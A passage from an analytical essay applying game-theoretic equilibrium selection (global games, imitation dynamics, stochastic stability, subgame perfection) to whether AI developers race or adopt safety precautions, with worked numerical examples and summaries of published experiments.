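The last condition concerns public information. Suppose both companies read the same risk report, which estimates p with a standard error of τ, and each also has a private estimate with a standard error of σ. If the report is much more accurate than the private estimates, both companies rely on it, each knows that the other does, and the original game with its two equilibria returns. For their example of two investors, Morris and Shin show that the equilibrium is unique whatever the public estimate turns out to be if

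(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

In the race game, the limit on the right is about 36 instead of 2π because the payoffs differ. If the report has a standard error of 10 percentage points, the private estimates can have errors of up to 7.6 points. This maximum falls to about 2 points if the report's error is 5 points, and to about a third of a point if the report's error is 2 points. Private information therefore has to improve much faster than public information for the prediction to stay unique. Two AI companies that read the same independent evaluations may easily fail to meet this condition.

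An accurate public report of the risk removes the unique equilibrium, and whether that is bad depends on the level of danger. When the danger is between 0.515 and 0.660, private doubts lead to racing, so the report can only help, by making joint safety possible again. When it is between 0.660 and 0.921, private doubts already lead to Safe, and the report makes a joint race possible again.

Even a report that is too imprecise to restore both equilibria influences companies more than its information about the risk justifies. Suppose the report has an error of 10 points and the private estimates have errors of 5. If the report puts the risk at 60 per cent, a company plays Safe only if its estimate from both sources together is above 73 per cent. If the report puts the risk at 70 per cent, the threshold falls to 61 per cent. A company whose combined estimate is 67 per cent would therefore race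 in the first case and play Safe in the second, because the report also affects what it thinks its rival has concluded.

Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan showed in 2006 that multiple equilibria can also return when a better-informed policymaker moves first, because the players treat the policy as evidence of what the policymaker knows. If a regulator imposed an emergency safety rule, companies would learn something about the danger from the rule, and the result could depend on how each expected the other to interpret it.

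Companies that tell each other their private estimates have a reason to exaggerate the risk. At p = 0.6, a racing company earns 48.64 if its rival is careful and 27.2 if its rival races, so it wants its rival to believe that the danger is great, whatever it believes itself. Morris and Shin show that an investment game with this feature has no equilibrium in which players report honestly and reach the efficient outcome, though partly informative talk may still help. A company's warning about its own technology is therefore weak evidence for a competitor. Evaluations by outsiders, whose results the company can't shape, avoid this problem.

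### Other doubts select other equilibria

Global games assume a particular pattern of doubt, and this choice is open to question because a different pattern can select a different strategy. Weinstein and Yildiz proved in 2007 that, if players consider a rich enough range of payoffs possible, then for any strategy that survives the elimination in the original game, some small change in their beliefs makes it the only one that survives.

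Suppose both companies in the race game are sure that p is 0.6, each is sure that the other is sure, and so on for a hundred steps. The belief at the hundredth step is about a company that thinks p is 0.95. That company would play Safe. A company sure of facing it would also play Safe, since Safe would yield 59 and racing 48.64, and the same reasoning carries back through all hundred steps to the actual companies. If the company at the far end instead thinks p is 0.5, the same chain leads the actual companies to race. No one could distinguish these two situations through conversation or an audit, because they differ only in a belief about beliefs a hundred steps away.

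This weakens the claim that uncertainty as such favours the risk-dominant equilibrium. The selection comes from a specific kind of uncertainty, in which each company makes a similar error and everyone knows how large the errors tend to be. This reasonably describes two laboratories running similar tests on similar models, but it fits less well if one company's leaders consider the danger a fantasy and the other's consider it likely.

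Laboratory results support the theory fairly well. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* describes the experimental support for this method of selection as strong, citing studies from 2009 and 2014. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels compared public and private information in a 2004 experiment modelled on currency attacks. In both conditions, subjects used cutoffs that moved with the payoffs as the global-game solution predicts. But with public information they coordinated on cutoffs between that solution and the payoff-dominant one. People therefore behave somewhat more cooperatively than the theory implies. Public information permits several outcomes in principle, but it did not make the subjects' behaviour chaotic.

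### Shared uncertainty about where the danger begins

If both companies have the same uncertain estimate of p, nothing selects an equilibrium. Expected payoffs depend only on the average value of p, so both equilibria remain when that average is 0.6. Uncertainty about where a danger begins can have a larger effect, because it can change the structure of the game.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this with 400 students in Magdeburg, divided into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each for a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to every member. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

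With a known threshold of 150 chips, this is a coordination game. If everybody else buys 15 chips, a student who buys only 14 saves €1 and loses €15. Buying nothing is also an equilibrium, since no student can reach the threshold alone. In another condition, the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 to 200, which turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Each additional chip in that range reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. Together with the direct return of €0.05, this gives the buyer €0.20 back on a chip that costs €1, while the group as a whole gets €2.

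| Condition | Average chips per group | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss known | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Loss uncertain (€10 to €20) | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold uncertain (100 to 200) | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. When the threshold was uncertain, students proposed higher targets than before, averaging about 166 chips, but most then bought fewer chips than they had pledged. The theory correctly predicted that cooperation would collapse, though it predicted no purchases and students still bought some chips.

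AI developers may be in the worse position, because they are unsure both how bad an accident would be and at what level of capability a system becomes dangerous. If each additional precaution only slightly reduces a danger that everyone shares, caution is not an equilibrium, so no selection rule will produce it.

Better evaluations could in principle restore the coordination game by narrowing the range, but they would have to narrow it a great deal. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied the width of the range in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. According to Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, no group avoided catastrophe when the threshold lay between 140 and 160, but 40 per cent of groups did when it lay between 145 and 155.

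Hurlstone and colleagues then tested warnings that arrive midway. Groups of six had ten rounds to pay into a common fund, and members lost 90 per cent of their remaining money if the fund fell short of a threshold. Initially the threshold could be anything from $0 to $240. In round six, some groups learned that the range was $84 to $156, and others that it was $108 to $132. The share of groups that paid in at least $120, the threshold's expected value, was 30 per cent without a warning, 40 per cent with the wider warning and 70 per cent with the narrower one. With ten groups in each condition, the difference between 30 and 70 per cent was not statistically significant, although the narrower warning clearly raised contributions in the later rounds. Only two of the ten groups that received it paid in the $132 needed to be certain of meeting the threshold.

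Uncertainty about competitors has different effects from uncertainty about the risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the model of Armstrong and colleagues to races in which the state with the better performance usually wins but luck also matters. They compare races in which states know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's, and look for the single symmetric equilibrium in each case. Learning a rival's capability makes states compete less if their capabilities are far apart and cut safety drastically if they are close. On balance, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless small leads almost guarantee victory. The information changes how much safety each state chooses within that single equilibrium, so these results do not depend on a rule for choosing between a safe equilibrium and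 a racing one.

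## Evolutionary models: which behaviour spreads among developers

Every selection rule so far assumes that developers reason about what their rivals will do. In evolutionary models, developers instead copy other developers who are doing better, and the models predict whichever strategy spreads. *Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023) traces the approach to John Maynard Smith and George Price, who introduced it in 1973 to explain contests between animals.

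### Two stable conventions

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it can resist a small group of newcomers who use a different strategy. Formally, strategy A is stable against strategy B if A earns more than B when the opponent plays A, or if they earn the same in that case and A earns more than B when the opponent plays B.

In the race game at p = 0.6, both strategies are evolutionarily stable, as in any stag hunt, because both pure equilibria are strict. Evolutionary stability therefore doesn't rule out either one.

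Replicator dynamics describe how the mix of strategies changes over time. Each strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. If x is the share of companies that play Safe and companies meet at random, then at p = 0.6

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(32.16x − 21.8).

The last bracket is the expected gain from choosing Safe, with the share x in place of the belief q. It changes sign at x = 0.678, so the switching belief is now a tipping point. If 70 per cent of companies start out Safe, all of them end up Safe, but if only 65 per cent do, all of them end up Unsafe. About two-thirds of the possible starting points lead to Unsafe, but that makes it the better forecast only if every starting point is equally likely, which is the same kind of assumption Harsanyi and Selten made about beliefs.

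### Imitation in a finite population

Replicator dynamics are deterministic because they assume a very large population. In a finite population, a run of chance imitations can push the industry past the tipping point in either direction. If this happens more easily in one direction, the model selects the equilibrium on that side.

The usual model has Z developers, each of which earns its average payoff from races against all the others. At each step, one developer compares itself with another picked at random and copies its behaviour with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other earns. The number β measures how strongly payoffs guide imitation. At β = 0, the developer copies with probability 1/2 whatever the payoffs. At high β, it nearly always copies a developer that earns more and rarely copies one that earns less.

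Occasionally a developer tries a new strategy at random. Suppose this is so rare that each new strategy dies out or takes over before the next appears. The industry is then almost always uniform, and the model's forecast is the share of time it spends in each uniform state, known as the stationary distribution. With two strategies, this depends on two fixation probabilities: the chance that one Safe company eventually converts an Unsafe industry, and the chance that one Unsafe company converts a Safe industry. At p = 0.6, the first divided by the second is

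exp{β[(Z/2)(10.36 − 21.8) − (59 − 27.2)]}.

The numbers 10.36 and 21.8 are the losses from deviating alone, and comparing them shows which strategy is risk-dominant. Their difference matters more as Z grows, so the risk-dominant strategy prevails in a large population. The last term works against Safe because a Safe company can't race against itself, so it has one fewer Safe rival than an Unsafe company does.

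With 100 companies and an imitation strength of β = 0.001, a lone Safe company's behaviour spreads to the whole industry with a probability of 0.56 per cent, and a lone Unsafe company's with a probability of 1.02 per cent. The industry is Safe about 35 per cent of the time. With β = 0.01, it is Safe only 0.2 per cent of the time, so stronger imitation changes the model's prediction from a moderate tilt towards racing to almost constant racing.

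If payoffs had no influence, any newcomer would take over with probability 1/Z, here 1 per cent. In a large population with weak imitation, a newcomer beats this probability if its strategy would be the better reply when one-third of the population used it. *The effects of herding and dispersal behaviour on the evolution of cooperation* credits this result, known as the one-third law, to Taylor and colleagues. In the race game, a lone Safe company meets the condition above p = 0.729 and a lone Unsafe one below p = 0.603. The risk-dominance threshold of 0.660 lies between these values, where both fixation probabilities are below 1/Z and the forecast depends on which is larger.

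The law holds only if imitation is weak relative to the size of the population. *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* states this condition in its calculations. At p = 0.6 and β = 0.01, the lone Unsafe company takes over only 0.5 per cent of the time, although the law predicts more than 1 per cent.

### A race among a hundred developers

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, applied this method to AI, and their model became the baseline for several later ones. A Safe developer finishes the race in W rounds, while an Unsafe one works s times as fast and finishes in W/s. The winner collects a prize B, which developers share if they finish together. In each round, the two developers also divide a market worth b in proportion to their speeds, and a Safe developer pays a cost c for its precautions. With some probability,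 others find out that a developer is Unsafe, and it earns nothing that round. A developer that always plays Unsafe suffers a setback with probability p and loses everything.

The population contains three strategies. AS always plays Safe, AU always plays Unsafe, and CS, familiar from Fernández Domingos and Han, plays Safe first and then copies its rival's last move.

In what Han and colleagues call the early regime, the race is short and the prize is far larger than anything a developer earns along the way. In their main example, W is 100, B is 10,000, b is 4, c is 1 and s is 1.5. They measure payoffs per round, so a developer that finishes in fewer rounds also earns more of the prize per round.

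| Own choice / rival's choice | Prize per round | All payoffs per round, with a 50% chance of being found out |
|---|---|---|
| Safe / Safe | B/2W | 51 |
| Safe / Unsafe | 0 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe / Safe | (1 − p)sB/W | 151.2(1 − p) |
| Unsafe / Unsafe | (1 − p)sB/2W | 76.5(1 − p) |

If one ignores everything except the prize and divides by B/2W, the four payoffs become 1, 0, 2s(1 − p) and s(1 − p). Two Safe developers do better than two Unsafe ones if 1 is greater than s(1 − p), or

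p > 1 − 1/s.

Safe is risk-dominant (the better reply to a 50/50 belief) if 1 + 0 is greater than 2s(1 − p) + s(1 − p), or

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

Han and colleagues use these two boundaries to define three zones. In the innovation zone, where risk is low, developers race and are better off for it. In the dilemma zone, they race although they would be better off playing Safe, and in the compliance zone, they play Safe. When s is 1.5, AU takes over the simulated population at a risk of 0.6, and AS and CS take over at a risk of 0.9. Copying the rival makes no difference in the early regime, because by the time a CS developer responds, its rival is already ahead and will win the prize.

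Han and colleagues do not calculate a third boundary that follows from the same payoffs. Everybody playing Safe is a Nash equilibrium if 1 is at least 2s(1 − p), or

p ≥ 1 − 1/(2s).

For s = 1.5, the three boundaries are 0.33, 0.67 and 0.78. The full payoffs in the last column of the table give 0.33, 0.66 and 0.77. All-Unsafe is also an equilibrium at every risk up to 0.976.

| Setback risk (s = 1.5) | Zone | Kind of game | Pure equilibria | Imitation favours |
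|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Innovation | Deadlock | Both Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | Dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Both Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | Dilemma | Stag hunt | Both Safe; both Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Above 0.78 | Compliance | Stag hunt | Both Safe; both Unsafe | Safe |

The dilemma zone thus contains two different games. In three-quarters of it, the payoffs alone lead to racing, so any solution concept based on Nash equilibrium would predict it. Racing in the remaining quarter results from the imitation process, and payoff dominance would predict caution there.

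If N developers compete in the same race, the collective boundary stays at 1 − 1/s. However, Han and colleagues find that the risk-dominance boundary rises to 1 − 1/(N·H·s), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. The Nash boundary rises to 1 − 1/(Ns). With five developers and s = 1.5, the risk-dominance boundary is 0.94 and the Nash boundary is 0.87. Adding developers therefore widens the dilemma zone mainly by turning stag hunts into prisoner's dilemmas.

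In the late regime, where the race lasts a million rounds, the prize hardly matters and developers compete for current revenue. Without monitoring, two Unsafe developers earn more than two Safe ones as long as the risk is below 0.5, but CS is risk-dominant over AU from 0.25 upwards. Between those values the population is too cautious to earn the most it could, so Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking. This gap arises because the payoffs include no losses from setbacks for a CS developer, even after it has switched to Unsafe. If it faced the same risk as its rival, the threshold for CS would also be 0.5 and the gap would disappear. With monitoring, a similar gap remains because developers avoid Unsafe for fear of being found out.

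### When to regulate

Han and colleagues advise regulators to restrain unsafe development in the early dilemma zone. They expect that rules will have no effect in the compliance zone and may do harm in the innovation zone. Writing for a general audience, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) added that the races due to end soonest will be the most important to regulate.

The extra boundary changes this advice. At a risk of 0.5, which is a prisoner's dilemma, a lone racer among Safe developers earns 75.6 per round instead of 51, so a penalty would have to take away at least 24.6 per round for as long as the race lasts. At 0.7, the lone racer earns only 45.36, less than it would by staying Safe, so a temporary rule might be enough. With Han and colleagues' 100 developers and their β of 0.1, only about one lone racer in 2,600 would convert an all-Safe population at that level of risk. The stationary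 distribution still consists almost entirely of racing, because a lone Safe developer is even less likely to convert a population of racers. But an industry that a regulator had moved to Safe could remain there for a long time.

In the compliance zone, by contrast, the stationary distribution at a risk of 0.8 is almost entirely Safe, yet a lone Safe developer would convert a racing industry with a probability of roughly one in ten trillion, so developers who were already racing would in practice continue. A rule that moved half of them to Safe would very probably lead the rest to switch too. Regulation could therefore matter a great deal in the zone where the model is supposed to show that it is unnecessary. Han and colleagues do allow that incentives might speed up the adoption of safe behaviour there.

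*To Regulate or Not*, the 2020 journal version, opens with the idea that belief in an AI race can bring one about, whether or not the race is real. With these payoffs, that can happen only above 0.67, because below that Unsafe is the better choice whatever a developer believes about its rivals.

The innovation zone depends on measuring payoffs per round. Two racing developers split the same prize as two careful ones but get it sooner, which raises their average payoff per round. If developers cared about the total prize instead, the three boundaries would be 0, 0.5 and 0.67 at any speed, and there would be no innovation zone in a short race. The model also defines social welfare as the developers' average payoff. Han and colleagues extend setbacks to a racer's competitors and find little change in the early regime, but they don't include separate harm to the public. A regulator concerned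 about accidents that harm bystanders would therefore set the boundary for intervention lower than it is in the model.

### Developers with many rivals and developers with few

In the models so far, every developer is equally likely to meet every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed AS and AU developers on networks, where each races against its neighbours and copies one of them. On a square grid of 1,024 developers with four neighbours each, the results hardly differed from those of a fully mixed population. On scale-free networks of 1,000 developers, where a few hubs have many links and most developers have few, unsafe development became much less common in the early dilemma zone. The reduction was larger when a developer's rivals also tended to be each other's rivals.

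The result depends on how developers measure success. Cimpeanu and colleagues add up a developer's payoffs from all its races, and most of the effect disappeared when they divided by the number of links instead. The payoffs from Han and colleagues' example suggest why. At a risk of 0.5, a Safe hub in 20 races against Safe rivals earns 1,020 per round in total, while an Unsafe developer in two races against Safe rivals earns about 151. A neighbour that compares totals therefore copies the hub, but one that compares earnings per race copies the Unsafe developer, which earns 75.6 per race to the hub's 51. The hub would earn 1,512 by switching to Unsafe, so this isn't an equilibrium among developers who choose best replies. It persists because imitators attribute the hub's higher total to its safe behaviour, when it comes from being in more races.

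Cimpeanu and colleagues also tested the effect of making some developers always play Safe. Committing the best-connected developers to safety led many others to choose it in the early dilemma zone, and in the late regime a single committed developer at the largest hub was usually enough to convert the whole network. In a fully mixed population, committing 10 per cent of developers had very little effect on the rest. They conclude that regulators could concentrate on a few influential firms, which is plausible if smaller firms follow the leaders' practices. However, the same intervention suppressed useful risk-taking in long races with low risk.

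### A hundred developers or five

Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI systems, and the large-population results do not apply to so few. The next table shows the setback risk above which a lone Safe developer is more likely to take over an Unsafe industry than a lone Unsafe developer is to take over a Safe one, assuming each pair of developers still plays the two-player game.

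| Number of developers | Race game | Early regime of Han and colleagues (s = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.956 | Never |
| 3 | 0.826 | 0.905 |
| 5 | 0.749 | 0.846 |
| 10 | 0.701 | 0.810 |
| 100 | 0.664 | 0.781 |
| Very many | 0.660 | 0.778 |

Imitation among a few rivals favours racing more than risk dominance does, because companies tend to copy a rival that earns more than they do. Suppose two Safe companies earn 59 each at p = 0.6 and one tries Unsafe. Its payoff falls to 48.64, which is a failure if it cares only about its own profit, but its rival's payoff falls to 5.4, so the rival is likely to copy it.

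Developers in a small industry also have few outcomes to learn from. The payoff of 48.64 is an average over racers who keep 121.6 and racers who lose everything. A hundred developers running many races could observe this average, but five developers in a single race might see one racer that has so far avoided a setback and conclude that the payoff from racing is 121.6. If accidents are rare and severe, copying visible success will spread Unsafe until the first accident.

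Han and colleagues argue that models are needed to work out which conditions matter, because data on the race don't yet exist. They present their model as a baseline and argue that a regulator needs to know only whether a race will be short or long, not its exact length. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, say that existing models focus too much on winner-takes-all races and neglect the users whose trust affects how fast AI spreads. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which had language models play the race game, uses the evolutionary forecast only as a qualitative benchmark, because its players are not a sample from an evolving population.

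This defence works better for claims about the direction of an effect than for claims about a threshold. Higher setback risk favours Safe for any number of developers in the table, but whether a risk of 0.7 leads to caution in the race game depends on whether there are ten developers or a hundred.

The model can also apply to a small number of companies if the population consists of ideas instead of companies. *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas* treats each player as holding a population of competing ideas, with imitation taking place among that player's own ideas. In AI, these would be the many proposals inside each company, so two companies would be enough. The process tests two of a player's ideas against the same idea of the opponent. At p = 0.6, a company facing a Safe rival would therefore compare a payoff of 59 from Safe with 48.64 from racing and tend to stay Safe, whereas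 a company that copied its more successful rival would start to race.

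## Stochastic stability: which convention lasts when developers make mistakes

In the imitation models, developers copy whoever earns more. In most models of stochastic stability, they instead choose the best reply to the industry's recent behaviour, but occasionally do the opposite by mistake. An industry that has settled on Safe or Unsafe would stay there forever if nobody made mistakes. Mistakes eventually move it out of either convention, and the theory predicts that it will spend most of its time in the one that is harder to leave.

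Foster and Young introduced stochastic stability in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (1990) because evolutionary stability does not describe what happens in the long run when chance keeps disturbing a population. A convention is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends playing it does not approach zero as the rate of mistakes approaches zero. Usually only one convention is stochastically stable, and the population plays it almost all the time when mistakes are rare.

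### Counting mistakes

Suppose ten developers play the two-strategy race game in every period. Each sees what share of the ten played Safe in the previous period and chooses the best reply to it. With a small probability ε, each developer independently makes a mistake and plays the other strategy.

At p = 0.6, Safe is the better reply only if the share of developers playing Safe is above the switching belief of 0.678, so at least seven of the ten must play Safe. If the industry is Safe and three developers make a mistake, seven are still Safe, and everyone aims for Safe in the next period. If four make a mistake, everyone switches to Unsafe. Leaving the Unsafe convention takes seven mistakes at once. The chance that four given developers err together is ε⁴, and for seven it is ε⁷, so as mistakes become rare, the chance of leaving Unsafe becomes negligible compared with the chance of leaving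 Safe. Unsafe is therefore stochastically stable.

At p = 0.9, the switching belief is only 0.029. A single mistake is enough to end the Unsafe convention, while all ten developers would have to err together to end the Safe one, so Safe is stochastically stable. This result depends on developers choosing best replies. A lone Safe developer earns 5.4, less than any of its Unsafe rivals, so an imitator would not copy it. A developer choosing a best reply switches to Safe anyway, because Safe does much better if its next rival might be Safe too.

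In a large industry, Safe breaks down if a share 1 − q* of developers switch by mistake, and Unsafe breaks down if a share q* do. Unsafe is harder to break if q* is above one half, which is also the condition for Unsafe to be risk dominant. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, reached this result for symmetric two-by-two games. The result doesn't seem to depend on everyone reasoning equally well. Nax and Newton (2022), in *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run*, found that differences in strategic reasoning strongly affect behaviour in the short run, but that strategies meeting a generalised form of risk dominance still emerge in the long run.

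The number of mistakes needed to break a convention depends on which choices developers observe. If each developer considers only the other developers' choices, then at p = 0.6 it takes three mistakes to break the Safe convention and eight to break the Unsafe one. In Young (1993), *The Evolution of Conventions*, players respond to a sample of past play instead of all the choices in the last period. If each developer looks at five choices drawn from a longer record, Safe is the best reply if at least four of them are Safe. Two Unsafe mistakes can then break the Safe convention if developers happen to keep drawing them, while it takes four Safe mistakes to break the Unsafe convention. The mistakes can happen in different periods, as long as they are on the record together.

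### How long the long run takes

The next table gives the average wait for enough simultaneous mistakes if each of the ten developers errs 5 per cent of the time.

| Setback risk p | Mistakes that break Safe | Mistakes that break Unsafe | Periods until Safe breaks | Periods until Unsafe breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2 | 9 | 12 | 54 billion |
| 0.6 | 4 | 7 | 970 | 12 million |
| 0.75 | 8 | 3 | 620 million | 87 |
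| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 10 trillion | 2.5 |

At p = 0.6, this industry spends 99.99 per cent of its time Unsafe in the long run. But each period is a whole race, since developers commit to one strategy at the start, and an industry that begins Safe has a 99 per cent chance of still being Safe after ten races. If AI developers run only one or a few decisive races, the convention they start with matters far more than the one that is stochastically stable. Near either end of the coexistence range, switches between conventions happen soon enough for the theory to give a useful forecast. At p = 0.9, an Unsafe industry would probably turn Safe within a few races.

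Rarer mistakes give a sharper prediction of which convention lasts, but they also make switches between conventions take longer. If the error rate falls from 5 to 1 per cent, the Safe convention at p = 0.6 lasts about 500,000 periods instead of 970. The theory gives a definite answer only in the limit where mistakes disappear, and the wait for a switch is then infinite.

At p = 0.6, the Safe convention also lasts much longer when there are more developers. With five developers, it breaks when two make mistakes at once. This happens about once in 44 periods, so there is a one-in-five chance of it within ten periods. With a hundred developers, 33 would have to make mistakes at once, which takes about 800 quadrillion periods on average.

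Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that history largely determines behaviour in a large population where anyone may meet anyone. When players interact only with a few neighbours, the population can reach its long-run convention much sooner. For example, if developers are arranged in a circle and each responds only to the two beside it, a developer with one Unsafe neighbour prefers Unsafe at p = 0.6. If two adjacent developers choose Unsafe by mistake, each has an Unsafe neighbour and so stays Unsafe, and the developers on either side of them switch to Unsafe. The Unsafe group then grows by two in every period until it includes everyone.

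In a circle of ten developers, some adjacent pair errs about once every 42 periods, and in a circle of a hundred, about once every five. With a hundred developers, Unsafe then takes at most 49 more periods to spread, which cuts the wait from 800 quadrillion periods to a few dozen. Safe spreads from an adjacent pair in the same way when p is between 0.660 and 0.921. But the leading AI developers watch all their main rivals, so they are probably more like the fully mixed group than the circle. Local interaction is more plausible among smaller firms that build products for separate countries or industries.

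### Mistakes that depend on the convention

The analysis so far assumes that developers make mistakes equally often under both conventions. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) shows that changing this assumption can change which convention lasts. In its example, one convention has a payoff of 8 and the other a payoff of 6, but the lower-payoff convention is harder to disrupt, so the population ends up there when error rates are equal. If mistakes instead occur at a rate ε near the lower-payoff convention and εᵃ near the higher-payoff one, a large population ends up at the higher-payoff convention for any exponent a above 3/2.

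The same thing can happen in the race game. Suppose that at p = 0.6 developers err at a rate of ε under Unsafe and ε² under Safe. The four mistakes needed to break the Safe convention are then as unlikely as eight under Unsafe. Breaking the Unsafe convention takes only seven, so Safe becomes stochastically stable. With a hundred developers, however, breaking Safe is as unlikely as 66 mistakes under Unsafe, while breaking Unsafe takes 68, so Unsafe is stable again. In a large industry, the exponent would have to be above 2.1 for Safe to be stable.

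If mistakes under Safe are a fixed fraction as common as under Unsafe, say a tenth, the number of mistakes needed to leave each convention still decides which one lasts as both error rates shrink towards zero. At actual error rates, the difference does matter. If ten developers err 5 per cent of the time under Unsafe and about 0.45 per cent of the time under Safe, the industry spends equal time in the two conventions. Each convention then lasts about 12 million periods, so the outcome again depends on where the industry starts.

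Bergin and Lipman prove that if error rates can vary freely with the state of the population, a model with rare mistakes can yield any long-run prediction that was possible without them. In the race game, a modeller could get all Safe, all Unsafe or any division of time between the two. A modeller therefore needs a theory of why people make mistakes to select an equilibrium this way.

Mistakes could plausibly be more common under either convention. If mistakes are experiments, developers should experiment less when they are doing well. Under Safe they earn 59 and have no better outcome to look for, while under Unsafe they earn 27.2 and know that everyone could do better, so this theory favours Safe. But developers may instead be more careful to avoid mistakes when they would lose more. At p = 0.6, a single developer's mistake lowers its payoff by 10.36 under Safe and by 21.8 under Unsafe,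 so on this theory mistakes should be more common under Safe, which favours Unsafe.

Evidence on how people err in the race game is indirect. Fernández Domingos and Han compared an evolutionary model of their four-strategy race with their volunteers' choices. They first tried a mutation rate of 2 per cent and fairly strong imitation. Under these settings, the model's population concentrates on a dominant strategy that depends on the setback risk. The model matched the volunteers better with a mutation rate of 5 per cent and very weak imitation, which left the population more mixed. Behaviour this noisy is far from the limit in which mistakes disappear.

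Their volunteers were also more likely to play Unsafe just after an opponent had done so, whereas the mistake counts assume that developers err independently. Shared causes of error, such as a change of government or a rumour about a rival's breakthrough, would also violate that assumption. Suppose that in one period in a hundred a common shock makes each of the ten developers err with probability one half. At p = 0.6, the Safe convention then lasts about 107 periods instead of 970, and the Unsafe one about 580 instead of 12 million. The industry reaches its long-run pattern sooner, but the prediction is less definite because the industry is Unsafe 84 per cent of the time instead of almost always.

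Han and colleagues let developers change strategy at random in their imitation models of AI races. Fernández Domingos and Han also allow random changes, but neither group counts the mistakes needed to leave a convention. The counts for the race game come from applying the theory directly and are not forecasts from a published model of AI races.

### Copying the most successful strategy

*Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching* (Robson and Vega-Redondo, 1996) keeps the rare mistakes but changes how players meet and learn. Each player meets one randomly chosen opponent per period, and the population then moves towards whichever strategy earned more on average. In this model, the payoff-dominant convention is stochastically stable even if the other is risk-dominant.

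Suppose every developer in a racing industry at p = 0.6 switches to the strategy with the higher average payoff. If two developers play Safe by mistake and happen to meet, they earn 59 each while most of their rivals earn 27.2, so everyone copies them. Two mistakes are therefore enough to move an industry of any size to Safe. But a few Unsafe developers in a large Safe industry earn at most 48.64 each, while the average for Safe stays close to 59. The larger the industry, the more mistakes it takes to pull that average below 48.64.

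Miękisz pointed out in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* that this argument holds only if there are enough players. By his formula, at p = 0.6 a single mistake breaks the Safe convention if there are six developers or fewer, so Unsafe is stochastically stable. With ten developers, it takes two mistakes to break either convention. Two developers who play Safe by mistake convert the industry only if they are matched with each other, which has a probability of 1/9, while two who play Unsafe by mistake convert it only if they are not matched with each other, which has a probability of 8/9. The industry therefore races eight-ninths of the time. With fourteen or more developers, Safe is the only stochastically stable convention.

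Racing can return in a very large industry. Miękisz shows that if only one player revises its strategy at a time and the mistake rate is low but fixed, the risk-dominant strategy, here racing, prevails once there are enough players. Chance meetings then average out, so two Safe developers who happen to meet no longer raise the average payoff of their strategy. For a given mistake rate, an industry can therefore be too small or too large for this kind of copying to favour Safe.

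All of these results use the average payoff of 48.64 for a lone Unsafe developer. Suppose developers still copy the more successful strategy, but judge success by actual payoffs instead of averages. At p = 0.6, a lone Unsafe developer then out-earns every Safe developer 40 per cent of the time, so one mistake is enough to break the Safe convention, whatever the size of the industry. One developer playing Safe by mistake can also break the Unsafe convention, but only if every Unsafe developer suffers a setback. With ten developers, the chance that all nine do is about 1 per cent if setbacks are independent. As mistakes become rare, the industry therefore races about 97.5 per cent of the time.

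## Subgame perfection when a pause can be observed

In the games so far, each company chooses without seeing its rival's current choice. If one company can see the other pause, selecting an equilibrium in a stag hunt may not require a criterion such as risk dominance. Subgame perfection, which rules out threats that nobody would carry out, can be enough to leave only the safe equilibrium.

### One developer moves first

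Suppose that in the two-strategy race game at p = 0.6, one company (the leader) publicly commits to Safe or Unsafe, and the other (the follower) then chooses. Backward induction solves such a game from the last move to the first. If the leader has chosen Safe, the follower earns 59 from Safe and 48.64 from Unsafe, so it chooses Safe. If the leader has chosen Unsafe, the follower earns 5.4 from Safe and 27.2 from Unsafe, so it chooses Unsafe. The leader can predict these responses, so it expects 59 from Safe and 27.2 from Unsafe. Both companies therefore choose Safe.

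Nash equilibrium alone doesn't give this answer. Suppose the follower plans to race whatever the leader does. The leader then does best to race too, with a payoff of 27.2 instead of 5.4, so the follower never has to respond to a Safe leader. Neither company gains by changing its plan alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But it rests on an empty threat, because a follower facing a Safe leader would lose 10.36 by racing. Subgame perfection excludes the threat by requiring best replies at every point the game could reach, including points that equilibrium play never reaches.

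Throughout the coexistence range, the follower matches the leader, so the leader chooses between a payoff of 59 from playing Safe and 68(1 − p), which is at most 33, from racing. Joint Safe is therefore the only subgame perfect outcome from p = 0.515 upwards, while risk dominance selects racing up to 0.660.

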